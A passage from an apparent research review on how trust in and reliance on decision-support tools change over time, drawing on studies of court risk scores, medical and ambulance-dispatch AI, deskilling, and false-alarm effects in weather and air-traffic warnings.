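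Court risk scores and emergency tools probably differ most in their purpose. Lawmakers in Kentucky and Virginia wanted risk scores to reduce the number of people incarcerated, and a judge could accept a score as accurate while rejecting that policy. Flood forecasts leave less room for disagreement about policy because the officer and the tool's designers both want to prevent drownings, though they could still disagree about how many needless evacuations are acceptable. The court studies are therefore a reason to expect that a tool's effect will change after the first year, but a weaker reason to expect that emergency officials will gradually return to working without it.

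### Logistics planners, drivers and other users

Patricia Kahr's group, which also ran the experiment on prison sentences, interviewed logistics planners who had worked with an AI planning system for up to several years (*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, 2025). The planners knew the system was imperfect but came to trust it over time. According to de Jong, the study suggests that long-term trust depends on transparency, consistency and the professionals' own values as well as on performance.

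Kahr and colleagues also found that frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted the planners' trust by making it harder to understand what the system would do. An emergency office that installs every update may have the same problem, even if each version is more accurate than the last. The planners sometimes overrode recommendations they knew to be correct to protect colleagues' well-being, so, as with the Virginia judges, a rejected recommendation was not necessarily a sign of distrust.

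Interviews can bring out reasons like these, which logs don't record. But they measure changes in trust poorly, because a planner who now likes the system may remember her early doubts as milder or stronger than they were. The interviews would also have excluded anyone who had left the job out of frustration with the system.

In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash a tool that recommended which hours to work and estimated what they would earn. The drivers were meant to use it on seven days within a fortnight, but only 33 completed all seven. After each day's work, they rated their trust on a five-point scale, compared their earnings with the estimate and chose whether to keep using the tool.

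Drivers who felt they had earned at least as much as the tool predicted were about 21 percentage points more likely to maintain or increase their use of it, even after the researchers controlled for how much they trusted it. Trust ratings had no significant relationship with this choice. Drivers who saw a range of possible earnings with cautious wording reported slightly less trust than those who saw a single estimate, but they were about 27 points more likely to keep using the tool. The study measured reliance less precisely than these figures suggest, because the researchers also counted drivers who skipped the next day's survey as no longer relying on the tool.

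Reported trust rose during the study, but it rose faster on days when drivers felt that their earnings had fallen short of the estimate. On those days it grew by about 0.13 points a day, compared with about 0.01 on days when they felt that earnings had met the estimate. Trust started about half a point higher on the days that met the estimate, but in the researchers' model, leaving aside the exact size of the shortfall, that lead disappears after the fourth day. By the seventh day, the model gives higher trust after a disappointing day than after a good one.

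Average trust more likely rose because drivers dropped out than because disappointment made individual drivers more trusting. Chen and colleagues suspect that some drivers with certain versions of the tool left instead of reporting low trust. Suppose the 33 drivers who stayed always rated their trust at 4, and the 18 who left rated it at 2.5 on the first day. Average trust would rise from about 3.5 to 4 by the last day, although nobody had changed their mind.

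Unlike officials handling emergencies, the drivers made the same choice every day, risked only part of a day's income and learned the result by evening. Even so, three of the seven drivers interviewed said that the first day or two had affected their willingness to follow the tool for the rest of the study. An official whose first two alerts are both false might be similarly affected, but those alerts would be spread over six months instead of two days.

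Use can also grow quickly when nobody requires it. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university institute three times in six months. In the first survey, 11 of 21 people used AI daily, and in the third, 22 of 23 did. But people joined and left between surveys, so the figures do not describe the same group. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the increase may reflect the general spread of ChatGPT at the time.

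*The Dynamics of Trust and Trustworthiness Perceptions in a Government Agency* (Van Fossen, Bakare and colleagues, 2025) reports a weekly survey of 97 Florida residents about the National Hurricane Center during a 25-week hurricane season. It measured the public's trust in an agency rather than officials' trust in a tool. Individuals' ratings rose and fell considerably over the season, especially their ratings of the agency's ability. How trustworthy people found the agency one week predicted their trust the next, but several such links were much weaker across two weeks. If officials' trust in a tool fluctuates as much, an annual staff survey would mostly reflect how they felt that week.

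### Skill after long use

None of these studies tested people without the tool to see whether they had lost skill. The best-known evidence that this can happen comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics now use AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that began using such a system at the end of 2021 and then used it on some dates but not others.

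The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period | AI in use | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before | no | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | no | 648 | 22.4% |
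| Three months after | yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. In *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, Vaishya and Vaish (2026) regard such declines as consistent with doctors losing skills they stop using.

The study was observational, however, and all four centres introduced the AI, so it had no comparison group of doctors who worked through the same months without it. Anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. The number of colonoscopies rose 74%, from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The patients may also have differed between the two periods in ways that age and sex do not capture.

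The last row of the table strengthens this objection, because detection with AI was about 3 points lower than it had been without AI a few months earlier. If the doctors had lost skill and nothing else had changed, one would expect the AI to make up for at least part of the loss, and perhaps all of it. Either the AI made up for only half of a very rapid loss of skill, or something about the patients or the workload made adenomas less likely to be found in both groups.

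In the second period, detection was about 3 points higher with AI than without it. If the doctors did lose skill, that gap overstates the AI's benefit. A manager who tests a tool by switching it off for some events could overstate its benefit in the same way.

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of changing patients and workloads, but they last minutes instead of months. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Grace Liu, Brian Christian and colleagues (2026) had 1,222 people work on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension, with or without an AI assistant. After about ten minutes of help, participants who lost the assistant did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it.

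Ten minutes is too short to forget how to do arithmetic, so the participants more likely lost the will to struggle with a problem that the assistant would have solved at once. Something similar could have happened in Poland, where doctors knew on some days that the AI was off and would be back soon. Lost effort and lost skill would both lower detection, but a doctor who is making less effort could recover as soon as she knows she is on her own, whereas one who has lost skill would need practice. A follow-up that tested doctors during several months without AI could help to distinguish the two.

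A tool can also keep people from learning a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they had never used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. All then took a quiz without AI, and those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. The effect on learning also seems to depend on how people use the help. De Jong describes research by Christoph Riedl and Eric Bogert that tracked chess players' use of AI feedback over time and found that some improved while others stagnated, depending on how they engaged with it.

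Vaishya and Vaish make a related argument about surgeons. An experienced surgeon can treat AI advice as a second opinion because she can check it against her own knowledge, but a trainee may have nothing else to go on. In a flood office, an officer with twenty years' experience of the river may therefore be less at risk than a successor who has always had the tool. The county would not notice the difference until a storm cut the power and officers had to work without the tool.

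An official who gets four alerts a year has little chance to practise even without a tool, so a tool takes away fewer hours of practice than it does from a doctor who examines patients every week. But each hour matters more to her. If she also relies on the tool to warn her and stops reading the gauges on the many wet nights when no flood comes, she loses most of her practice at recognising an ordinary rise in water level. None of the studies on skill involved emergency officials or followed people through gaps of months between uses.

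### Drift, old habits and what could hide them

The long studies of officials show no general drift towards over-reliance. The scores' influence declined in Kentucky and Virginia, and staff in Allegheny County were more likely to follow the scores when the scores were correct. But trust or use grew among the logistics planners, the gig drivers and the German academics. This difference may have to do with choice. Judges received the scores because of a law or a state policy, while the drivers and academics could stop using their tools, so those who continued were disproportionately people whom the tools suited.

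These studies do not rule out that officials become over-reliant. Detecting over-reliance requires knowing when the advice was wrong, and only the Allegheny study had a measure of that. None of them examined whether officials rely on the absence of a warning. A bail score appears for every defendant, so a judge never has to decide what a missing score means.

Agencies drop out of long studies, as individuals do. A county that abandons its flood tool after two bad winters leaves no ten-year record. Researchers who study only the counties that kept their tools will find officials who are fairly content with them, and may wrongly infer that trust grows with experience.

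Updates to a tool make it hard to say which version users have experience with. Virginia tried out an earlier risk score in six judicial circuits, but it was so different from the statewide version that Stevenson and Doleac did not use the trial period to extend their main comparison. The state then raised the cutoff in 2004 and revised the tool in 2013. Virginia's score was a paper checklist, and a flood model that learns from new data could change more in one year than the checklist did in ten.

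Changes in the caseload can also look like changes in behaviour. Suppose judges release 80% of low-risk defendants and 40% of high-risk ones without bail. If the share of low-risk defendants falls from 70% to 50%, perhaps because police stop arresting people for minor offences, the overall release rate drops from 68% to 60%. The judges would seem stricter even though none of them had changed. Researchers can adjust for this if the files record each defendant's risk. The equivalent adjustment is harder in a flood office. Suppose an officer agreed with the tool on nine alerts in ten during five years of slow winter floods, and on six in ten during five years of cloudbursts. She may have lost trust in the tool or noticed that it is worse at cloudbursts. With about twenty alerts in each period, the agreement rate alone could not distinguish the two.

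## Evidence from emergency dispatch centres and emergency managers

Ambulance dispatch centres handle far more cases than a flood office. Copenhagen's emergency medical service takes about 130,000 calls a year, so even a tool that rarely issues an alert produces thousands of them within a year or two. That volume makes randomised trials on working dispatchers possible, but a review of studies published between January 2021 and August 2026 found only two, one in Copenhagen and one in Sweden (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*).

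### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest can talk the caller through chest compressions before the ambulance arrives. Recognising one by telephone is hard, partly because many patients still gasp, and callers and dispatchers often mistake gasping for normal breathing. In *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues (2024) reviewed 62 studies of the problem. In one of them, dispatchers who had handled more than four arrests in six years were better at recognising them, so some dispatchers evidently get little practice.

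Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that analyses the words in a call and recalculates the chance of a cardiac arrest every second. When the chance passed a threshold, a conspicuous alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics with six weeks of training in the job.

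Between September 2018 and December 2019 the software processed 169,049 calls. It missed another quarter of the centre's calls because the servers lacked capacity. It detected a possible cardiac arrest in 5,242 of the processed calls, and each time a random number determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. The researchers excluded 4,588 of these calls, mostly because the patient had not had a cardiac arrest, which left 654 confirmed arrests.

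| Outcome | Alert hidden (336 arrests) | Alert shown (318 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 304 (90.5%) | 296 (93.1%) |
| Average time until the software suspected an arrest | 1.33 minutes | 1.39 minutes |
| Average time until the dispatcher recognised it | 1.70 minutes | 1.71 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 208 (61.9%) | 206 (64.8%) |

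None of the differences was statistically significant. The paper reports P = .15 for recognition, while a standard test on the same counts gives about .23. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues searched the literature up to June 2024 and found no other randomised trial of any method for improving dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrest.

### Why four alerts in five were wrong

Across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests (its sensitivity), compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. It also correctly stayed silent on 97.4% of the other calls (its specificity). Yet only 17.8% of its alerts were right, because cardiac arrests are rare. Only 1,110 of the 169,049 calls concerned one, or about one in 152:

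- correct alerts: 1,110 × 0.850 ≈ 944
- false alerts: 167,939 × 0.026 ≈ 4,366
- positive predictive value: 944 / (944 + 4,366) ≈ 17.8%

The false alarm rate was therefore 2.6%, while the false alarm ratio was about 82%. For half of the alerts to be right at the same sensitivity, the software would need a false alarm rate of about 0.56%, less than a quarter of the actual rate. Raising the alert threshold would reduce false alarms, but the software would miss more arrests. Dispatchers were more selective, and were right 55.8% of the time when they suspected an arrest.

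The alerts may have been worth following despite their low predictive value. According to Blomberg and colleagues, if dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests. They would also have sent a full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 more patients who did not need one, raising the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%. That is about 28 needless responses for each extra arrest recognised. By the cost-loss reasoning described earlier, following every alert would be worthwhile if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as a needless response. Many people would accept that trade-off, though a service with very few doctors' vehicles might not.

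### Why the alerts changed so little

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, but the trial left little room for alerts to improve recognition. Dispatchers without alerts missed only 32 of 336 arrests, so even a perfect aid could have raised recognition by only 9.5 percentage points. The researchers had assumed a 10-point gain when they calculated the trial's size.

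Dispatchers who saw the alerts missed 22 cardiac arrests, compared with about 30 expected if the alerts had no effect. The alerts may therefore have prevented about a quarter of the misses, though the difference could easily be due to chance. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from a 1.6 percentage point decrease in the share of arrests recognised to a 6.8 point increase. At the upper end, the alerts would have prevented about seven in ten misses, so the trial was too small to show whether they were useless or very useful.

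The room for improvement was small partly because the trial included only calls that the software had flagged, and words clear enough for software are probably clear to a person too. Lee and colleagues describe a later study of errors made by a cardiac arrest detection system in use. The system tended to miss arrests when callers described symptoms misleadingly, reported normal breathing or had trouble with the language. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues list much the same obstacles for dispatchers, and an aid adds less when it fails on the same calls as the person using it.

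The high recognition rate does not explain why dispatchers were no faster with the alert. When the software hid its alert, dispatchers recognised the arrest 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared. When they saw the alert, they took 20 seconds. They could have saved most of the 22 seconds by accepting the alert at once.

A dispatcher who sees an alert may ask whether the patient is breathing, and the software's twenty-second lead is gone by the time the caller has checked and answered. The short lead can therefore explain the timing result if dispatchers checked alerts before believing them. However, the trial did not report when dispatchers sent the ambulance, so someone who sent it as soon as the alert appeared and kept questioning the caller could look the same in the results as someone who ignored the alert.

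Repeated false alarms may have led dispatchers to check the alerts. The centre's staff saw 2,581 alerts in 16 months, about five a day between them, and roughly four in five were false. But the trial provides no direct evidence that the false alerts wore down dispatchers' trust, because Blomberg and colleagues did not measure trust or report whether dispatchers' responses changed over time. Their database recorded whether dispatchers accepted or ignored each alert, so a monthly count could have shown whether acceptance fell. Comparing recognition rates by month would be much less informative, because dispatchers missed only about two cardiac arrests a month in each group.

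Dispatchers may also tolerate false alarms better than this explanation assumes. In *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, an interview study, most dispatchers considered sending too much help an acceptable way to avoid sending too little. One recalled a supervisor's remark that "you don't get any credit for not dispatching an ambulance". But they were describing their own caution, and people may be less forgiving of false alarms from software.

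Dispatchers may have had reason to check the tool's alerts from the first day. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the Copenhagen tool gave no explanation of its predictions. *To explain or not to explain?* adds that every alert appeared with the same confidence, so dispatchers had no way to decide when to defer to it. Suppose some alerts had a 60% chance of being right and others 5%. Dispatchers who could tell them apart might act immediately on the stronger ones, but if the alerts looked identical, they would have to treat them all alike.

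### False alerts and shared dispatchers

The main analysis excluded false alerts, so it could not measure over-reliance. Dispatchers saw 2,122 alerts on calls that were not cardiac arrests, and another 2,161 were hidden from them. If dispatchers sent a full response more often when they saw the false alert, the difference would be an estimate of how often the software misled them. Blomberg and colleagues report that dispatchers sent a full response to nearly two thirds of the patients with false alerts, but they do not give separate figures for shown and hidden alerts.

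The same dispatchers also handled calls in both groups. Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge that dispatchers might have learned from the alerts and become better at recognising arrests without them, which would make the alerts seem less useful. Dispatchers who had grown used to alerts might also have taken a blank screen as reassurance and done worse when the software hid an alert, which would make the alerts seem more useful. That habit was probably weak in Copenhagen, since a blank screen could also mean that the server was down. Randomising calls instead of dispatchers also means, as described earlier, that nobody experiences the tool as a permanent user would.

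### Choosing between waiting patients in Sweden

Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, examined change over time. Their trial ran from February 2021 to December 2024 in the Swedish regions of Uppsala and Västmanland. It covered situations in which at least two patients with low-priority calls were waiting and one ambulance became available.

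The dispatcher selected the waiting patients on the screen and pressed a button. In a random half of cases, the software marked the patient with the highest estimated risk, in red if its confidence level was high and in orange if it was lower. In the other half, it calculated the risks but did not show them. The dispatcher then consulted the nurses who had taken the calls and chose a patient. The choice counted as correct if the ambulance crew's first measurements, such as pulse and temperature, gave that patient the highest score on a standard scale of acute illness.

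Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of 660 situations with advice and 62.5% of 585 without it. Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time, partly because a tie counted as correct. The advice nearly doubled the dispatchers' margin over chance, from 6.8 points to 12.6. But the result is fragile (P = 0.047). Spangler and colleagues stopped the trial before reaching their planned sample of 1,500, and report that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing measurements could make the result non-significant. Lee and colleagues rate the trial as having a high risk of bias, compared with "some concerns" for the Copenhagen trial.

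The evidence that dispatchers used the advice is much stronger. They chose the software's preferred patient 54.0% of the time when they could not see its advice and 80.9% of the time when they could. Spangler and colleagues suspect that some dispatchers who were not shown the advice ran another comparison in the hope of seeing the software's scores. The researchers discarded 350 comparisons because the dispatcher ran another one before sending an ambulance, and 200 of those had started in the group without advice.

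Following the software every time would have given 72.2% correct choices, about four percentage points more than dispatchers achieved. Dispatchers overrode it in 19.1% of situations, so its choice would have been correct about 20 points more often than theirs in those cases. Some overrides counted as wrong may still have been justified. For example, a dispatcher might have sent the ambulance to someone in severe pain whose pulse and temperature were normal. But the researchers had told dispatchers to leave out cases in which location or conditions at the scene should decide the choice, so good reasons for overriding probably explain only part of the gap.

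The dispatchers also made little use of the colours:

| Software's confidence | Dispatchers followed its advice | Its preferred patient was the right choice |
|---|---|---|
| High (red) | 81.7% | 78.5% |
| Low (orange) | 80.3% | 67.4% |

Volunteers in Li and Steyvers's experiment learned to use an AI's stated confidence within 50 trials, but they found out the right answer after each one. The Swedish trial gave dispatchers no such feedback, and they may seldom learn the vital signs of the patients they sent help to, let alone of those who waited. Advice appeared in only about 14 of the analysed situations a month across all the staff, so each person may have seen it about as rarely as some emergency officials see theirs. Displaying confidence was not enough in the Swedish trial, though it might seem an obvious remedy for Copenhagen's identical alerts.

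Spangler and colleagues tested whether dispatchers complied more as they became used to the tool or less as they lost trust in it. They report no evidence of either, but they estimate that the odds of following the advice fell by 2% a month (95% confidence interval from a 3% fall to a 0.1% rise, P = 0.07). If the cases came evenly over the 46 months, a 2% monthly fall in the odds would take compliance from about 87% to about 73%. The data are consistent with both this substantial decline and no change.

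The tool's accuracy did not steadily decline, so worsening advice would not explain a fall in compliance. But the researchers retrained the tool with new data in December 2021 and again in June 2024, when the second centre joined with staff who had never used it. The monthly figure therefore reflects changes in the tool and its users as well as users' experience with it.

Dispatchers' accuracy without advice did not change noticeably either, so there is no sign that they learned from the tool or lost skill by using it. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out either effect, because its 95% interval includes both a fall in unaided accuracy from about 73% to 51% and a rise from about 57% to 68%.

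Advice also cut the median time between the dispatcher's request and the assignment of an ambulance from 202 seconds to 96. Spangler and colleagues take this as a sign of faster decisions. Dispatchers may have saved time by settling easy cases quickly or by talking less with the nurses who had spoken to the patients, and the timings do not show which. Talking less with the nurses would be a form of automation bias.

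Several differences could explain why the Swedish dispatchers followed their tool when the Copenhagen dispatchers apparently did not. The Swedish dispatchers asked for advice when they had to choose a patient, and every patient the tool recommended already needed an ambulance. The Copenhagen alerts interrupted conversations and were usually false alarms. A flood tool is more like the Copenhagen software in this respect.

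### Complex events handled by hand

Dispatchers also choose when to use a tool. *Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026) examined how ambulance dispatchers used a system that automatically assigns vehicles to medical emergencies. When events were more complex, dispatchers tended to use the system less and choose vehicles themselves, even though agencies often buy such systems to help with complex events.

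This could be misplaced distrust. In a complex event with several patients and vehicles, a person may overlook something that a computer would catch. The Swedish trial partly supports this reading, because dispatchers would have done better, by the trial's measure, if they had overridden the software less often.

It could also be sound knowledge of what the system lacks. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) describes how dispatchers who send specialist teams choose which calls to open, read the details, and sometimes listen in or ask someone at the scene for video. Events outside the call may interrupt them, and they may need an update on which teams are free before they can decide. A system with only the call record would lack much of this information, probably most of all in complicated events. In *Stewarding scarce response capacity*, Swedish dispatchers described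 weighing a patient's needs against the risk of leaving an area without cover, and the interviewers concluded that automation needed safeguards for such contextual judgement.

To decide between the readings, researchers would need to know whether dispatchers working by hand choose better than the system in complex events, because the pattern of use would look the same either way. Dispatchers may also assign manually for reasons unrelated to accuracy, for example because a complicated event takes longer to describe to the system than to handle.

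The complex events that dispatchers handle are probably both difficult and important, and in one laboratory experiment mentioned earlier, that combination made people rely more on themselves. But this does not establish that the dispatchers' self-confidence was justified.

The pattern also makes it easy to overestimate the benefit of such a system from operational records. For example, dispatchers might handle 100 simple events and 100 complex ones, and send the best vehicle in 90% of the simple events and 60% of the complex ones, whether or not they use the system. If they used it in 80 of the simple events and 30 of the complex ones, the records would show good decisions in 82% of events with the system and 67% without it, although it made no difference. An agency would have to compare events of similar complexity to avoid this mistake.

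### What emergency managers report

Most of the evidence on officials who plan evacuations and coordinate the response to whole disasters comes from what they tell interviewers. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) describes workshops and interviews that Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, held between December 2025 and March 2026 with 49 people from 37 organisations, including emergency managers, researchers and nonprofit leaders. Officials lacked confidence in the accuracy and reliability of current AI models, and they worried about losing oversight and about impaired human judgement. Many were also hopeful, especially that AI could relieve them of paperwork such as grant and budget management.

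Most of these doubts probably come from general impressions, since the companion RAND study found most state and local offices at the earliest stage of adoption, so they are not evidence that officials lost trust by using a tool. Greenberg and Anderson also cite research that found emergency managers less likely than the general public to use AI for decisions. In that research, practical concerns about implementing AI explained their reluctance better than a general fear of it.

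The RAND study gives some grounds for such concerns. Jensen and colleagues found that most products stop working when the internet connection fails, and that 68% of the companies selling them do not advertise 24-hour technical support. A manager may therefore be right to doubt that a tool will work during a hurricane, even if it is accurate on ordinary days.

Small staffs limit what officials can learn from one another. More than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff, according to figures that Greenberg and Anderson quote. The duty officer may have no colleague on site to give a second opinion on an alert or recall how the tool performed in past emergencies.

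Officials may also leave a tool unused without distrusting it. Foubert, Park and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 emergency management professionals for *Investigating the Role of AI in Emergency Management*, which describes commercial products as extremely costly and usually limited to narrow uses. Cost can keep an office from gaining the experience it would need to trust a tool.

People's stated attitudes to a tool can differ greatly from how they use it. *Implementation and use of computerised clinical decision support* describes paramedics in two ambulance services who received software to help them decide on care for older people who had fallen. They supported the idea in principle but used the software with only 12% of eligible patients. In interviews they described the equipment's technical limitations and its poor integration with their other systems. A survey of attitudes alone would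 have led a manager to expect much wider use. With chatbots, surveys may instead underestimate use, because staff whose agencies forbid them have a reason not to admit using them.

Interviews can reveal motives that logs cannot record. One dispatcher in the study of stroke calls said that staff who follow the protocol are "within acceptable limits", so that "it becomes your lifeline". If an automated recommendation became part of the protocol, dispatchers might follow it for the same protection, and high compliance in the logs would then be poor evidence of trust. But the interviews cannot show how many dispatchers think this way, or whether the same person would have said so five years earlier.

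### Scoring forecasts after each season

Weather forecasters have a better record to learn from than most emergency officials. After each hurricane season, the US National Hurricane Center compares its own forecasts and those of the computer models it consults with a final reconstruction of every storm. Since 2025 those models have included AI systems. The error in a track forecast is the distance between the storm's predicted and actual positions. Forecasters then compare that error with the error of a simple baseline, which uses only the storm's recent motion and the usual behaviour of past storms:

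skill = (baseline error − model error) / baseline error

If the baseline misses by 200 kilometres on average and a model by 100, the model's skill is 50%. Fair comparisons use only the storms and times that all the models forecast. Otherwise a model that ran only on easy storms would look better than it is.

A storm that lasts ten days, with a new forecast every six hours, provides about 40 forecasts to check. These forecasts are not independent, because a model that misjudges a storm on Monday will often misjudge it on Tuesday. Even so, forecasters can learn more about a model in one busy season than the duty officer can learn about her tool from a decade of alerts. The center can also compare its official forecasts with each model's to see whether forecasters improved on the guidance or would have done better to follow it.

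Such scores do not measure forecasters' trust, and last season's score may not apply to a model that its developers have since retrained. A model can also score well on average but fail in rare storms that strengthen unusually fast. The method would still suit a flood office. If the duty officer's tool also predicts the river's height every day, her county could check 365 predictions a year as well as four alerts, though most of those predictions would be for days when nobody was in danger.

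## Fatigue from repeated false alarms and from long hours

An official who ignores an alert on the fourth night of a flood may have concluded from three false alarms that the tool is unreliable (alert fatigue), or may be exhausted after sleeping only nine hours since the flood began (operator fatigue). A better tool would help with the first problem and rest with the second, so an office that confuses them may choose the wrong remedy.

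### False alarms in a road-salting game

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had 354 psychology students act as a company that salts a town's roads, deciding on each of 60 nights whether to salt after seeing a temperature forecast. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000. Under the cost-loss rule, they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

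Most participants also got advice from a decision aid, which recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing reached a threshold. The researchers gave different groups different thresholds:

| Threshold for recommending salt | Recommendations to salt | False alarms | Freezes the aid missed | Compliance score | Trust (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 1.05 | 2.33 |
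| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 1.16 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 1.17 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 1.00 | 2.76 |

The compliance score compares participants' decisions with those of people who had no aid. A score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference, and 1.16 means participants agreed with the aid 16% more often than people without it.

Nine extra false alarms raised the false-alarm ratio from 64% to 68% and cut the aid's influence from 16% to 5%, about half a standard deviation. Trust fell by 0.3 points, about a third of a standard deviation. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), the researchers called the effect moderate and concluded that false alarms may be "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings.

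Even this may overstate the effect of false alarms on trust. The 10% group received 11 more recommendations than the 20% group, all on nights when the chance of freezing was between 10% and 20%. Salting on those nights cost more than the expected penalty, so refusing was the right decision. The 10% group's decisions also cost about $37 more a night on average, but someone who obeyed the aid every time would have paid $42.50 more because its advice was worse.

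Reducing false alarms did not help much either. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly improve compliance or decision quality. At 40% the aid missed 11 of the 18 freezes and no longer influenced decisions. The compliance score also counts advice *not* to salt, so some of these participants were probably salting on nights when the advice was not to.

Students in an earlier version of the game saw 60 accurate forecasts and 60 inaccurate ones. Those who saw the inaccurate set first reported less trust in the accurate set (2.36 out of 5, compared with 2.86 for those who saw the accurate set first) and made worse decisions with it. A first winter of inaccurate forecasts could therefore affect how a duty officer uses a tool even after the vendor has fixed it, although these students had only minutes to change their minds.

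### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers get an automated conflict alert when two aircraft are on course to come too close together. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records around 497 of these alerts at five facilities. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, and how quickly.

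Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not leave more true ones unanswered or respond to them more slowly, and their aircraft did not lose the required separation more often. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the cry-wolf effect appeared to be absent. Controllers had often acted before the alert came.

That last finding limits what the study can show about trust. A controller who has already seen the conflict on her radar and is turning one of the aircraft doesn't need to believe the alert, so her recorded actions could be the same even if she thought it worthless. Similarly, the duty officer's response doesn't depend on trusting the tool if she watches the river gauges herself, but it does if she waits for an alert before checking them.

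The comparison also included few true alerts, about 263 in total, or 53 per facility. If controllers ignored 5% of true alerts at the best facility and 10% at the worst, the difference would be two or three alerts.

False alerts may be more common outside the five facilities that Wickens and colleagues studied. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in en-route control and 44% in terminal facilities were a nuisance. At one West African centre, experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*. A misalignment in how the system combined its position sensors was part of the cause. A controller there who ignored every alert would have been right more than 99% of the time. The results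 from the five facilities offer little guidance on how people behave when nearly every alert is false.

### Tornado warnings and the public

Most research on weather warnings concerns residents, who have no radar data to consult. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornado casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Where the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher, depending on how the local ratio was defined.

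Deaths are a more serious measure than survey answers, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether the people who died had ignored a warning. Regions with many false alarms may also be dangerous for other reasons. The southeastern states, for example, have frequent short-lived tornadoes, which are hard to warn of accurately, and many mobile homes, which give poor shelter. A statistical model can adjust for such differences only to the extent that the data capture them.

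For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues completed 804 telephone interviews with residents of counties affected by 17 tornadoes or warnings between 2008 and 2010, within about a month of each event. They estimated that residents of a county with a false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher had about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39% lower odds of sheltering as opposed to doing nothing.

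The researchers were right to urge caution about this result. Only 11% of the sampled households responded, and everyone in a county shared the same official ratio, so the 804 answers provide only 17 ratios to compare. Any other difference between those counties could have produced the pattern.

A much larger survey found no such link. For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in 12 southeastern states in 2016 and matched their answers to five years of county warning records. Neither a county's false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted on a warning.

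However, this survey had little chance of finding an effect. The county false-alarm ratio averaged about 88%, and it was 100% for about 30% of respondents. Counties averaged between 12 and 13 warnings in the five years, so a county at 88% had only one or two more real tornadoes than a county at 100%. Few residents would notice one or two tornadoes in five years, perhaps thirty miles from home.

In both surveys, people's impressions of the false alarm ratio were unrelated to the official figure. Respondents in the southeast estimated it at 39% on average. In the telephone interviews, nearly two thirds rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, though most of their counties had ratios above 50%. They also disagreed about what a false alarm was. Many meant a justified warning of a storm that then weakened, others meant a warning with no basis, and some meant a siren test.

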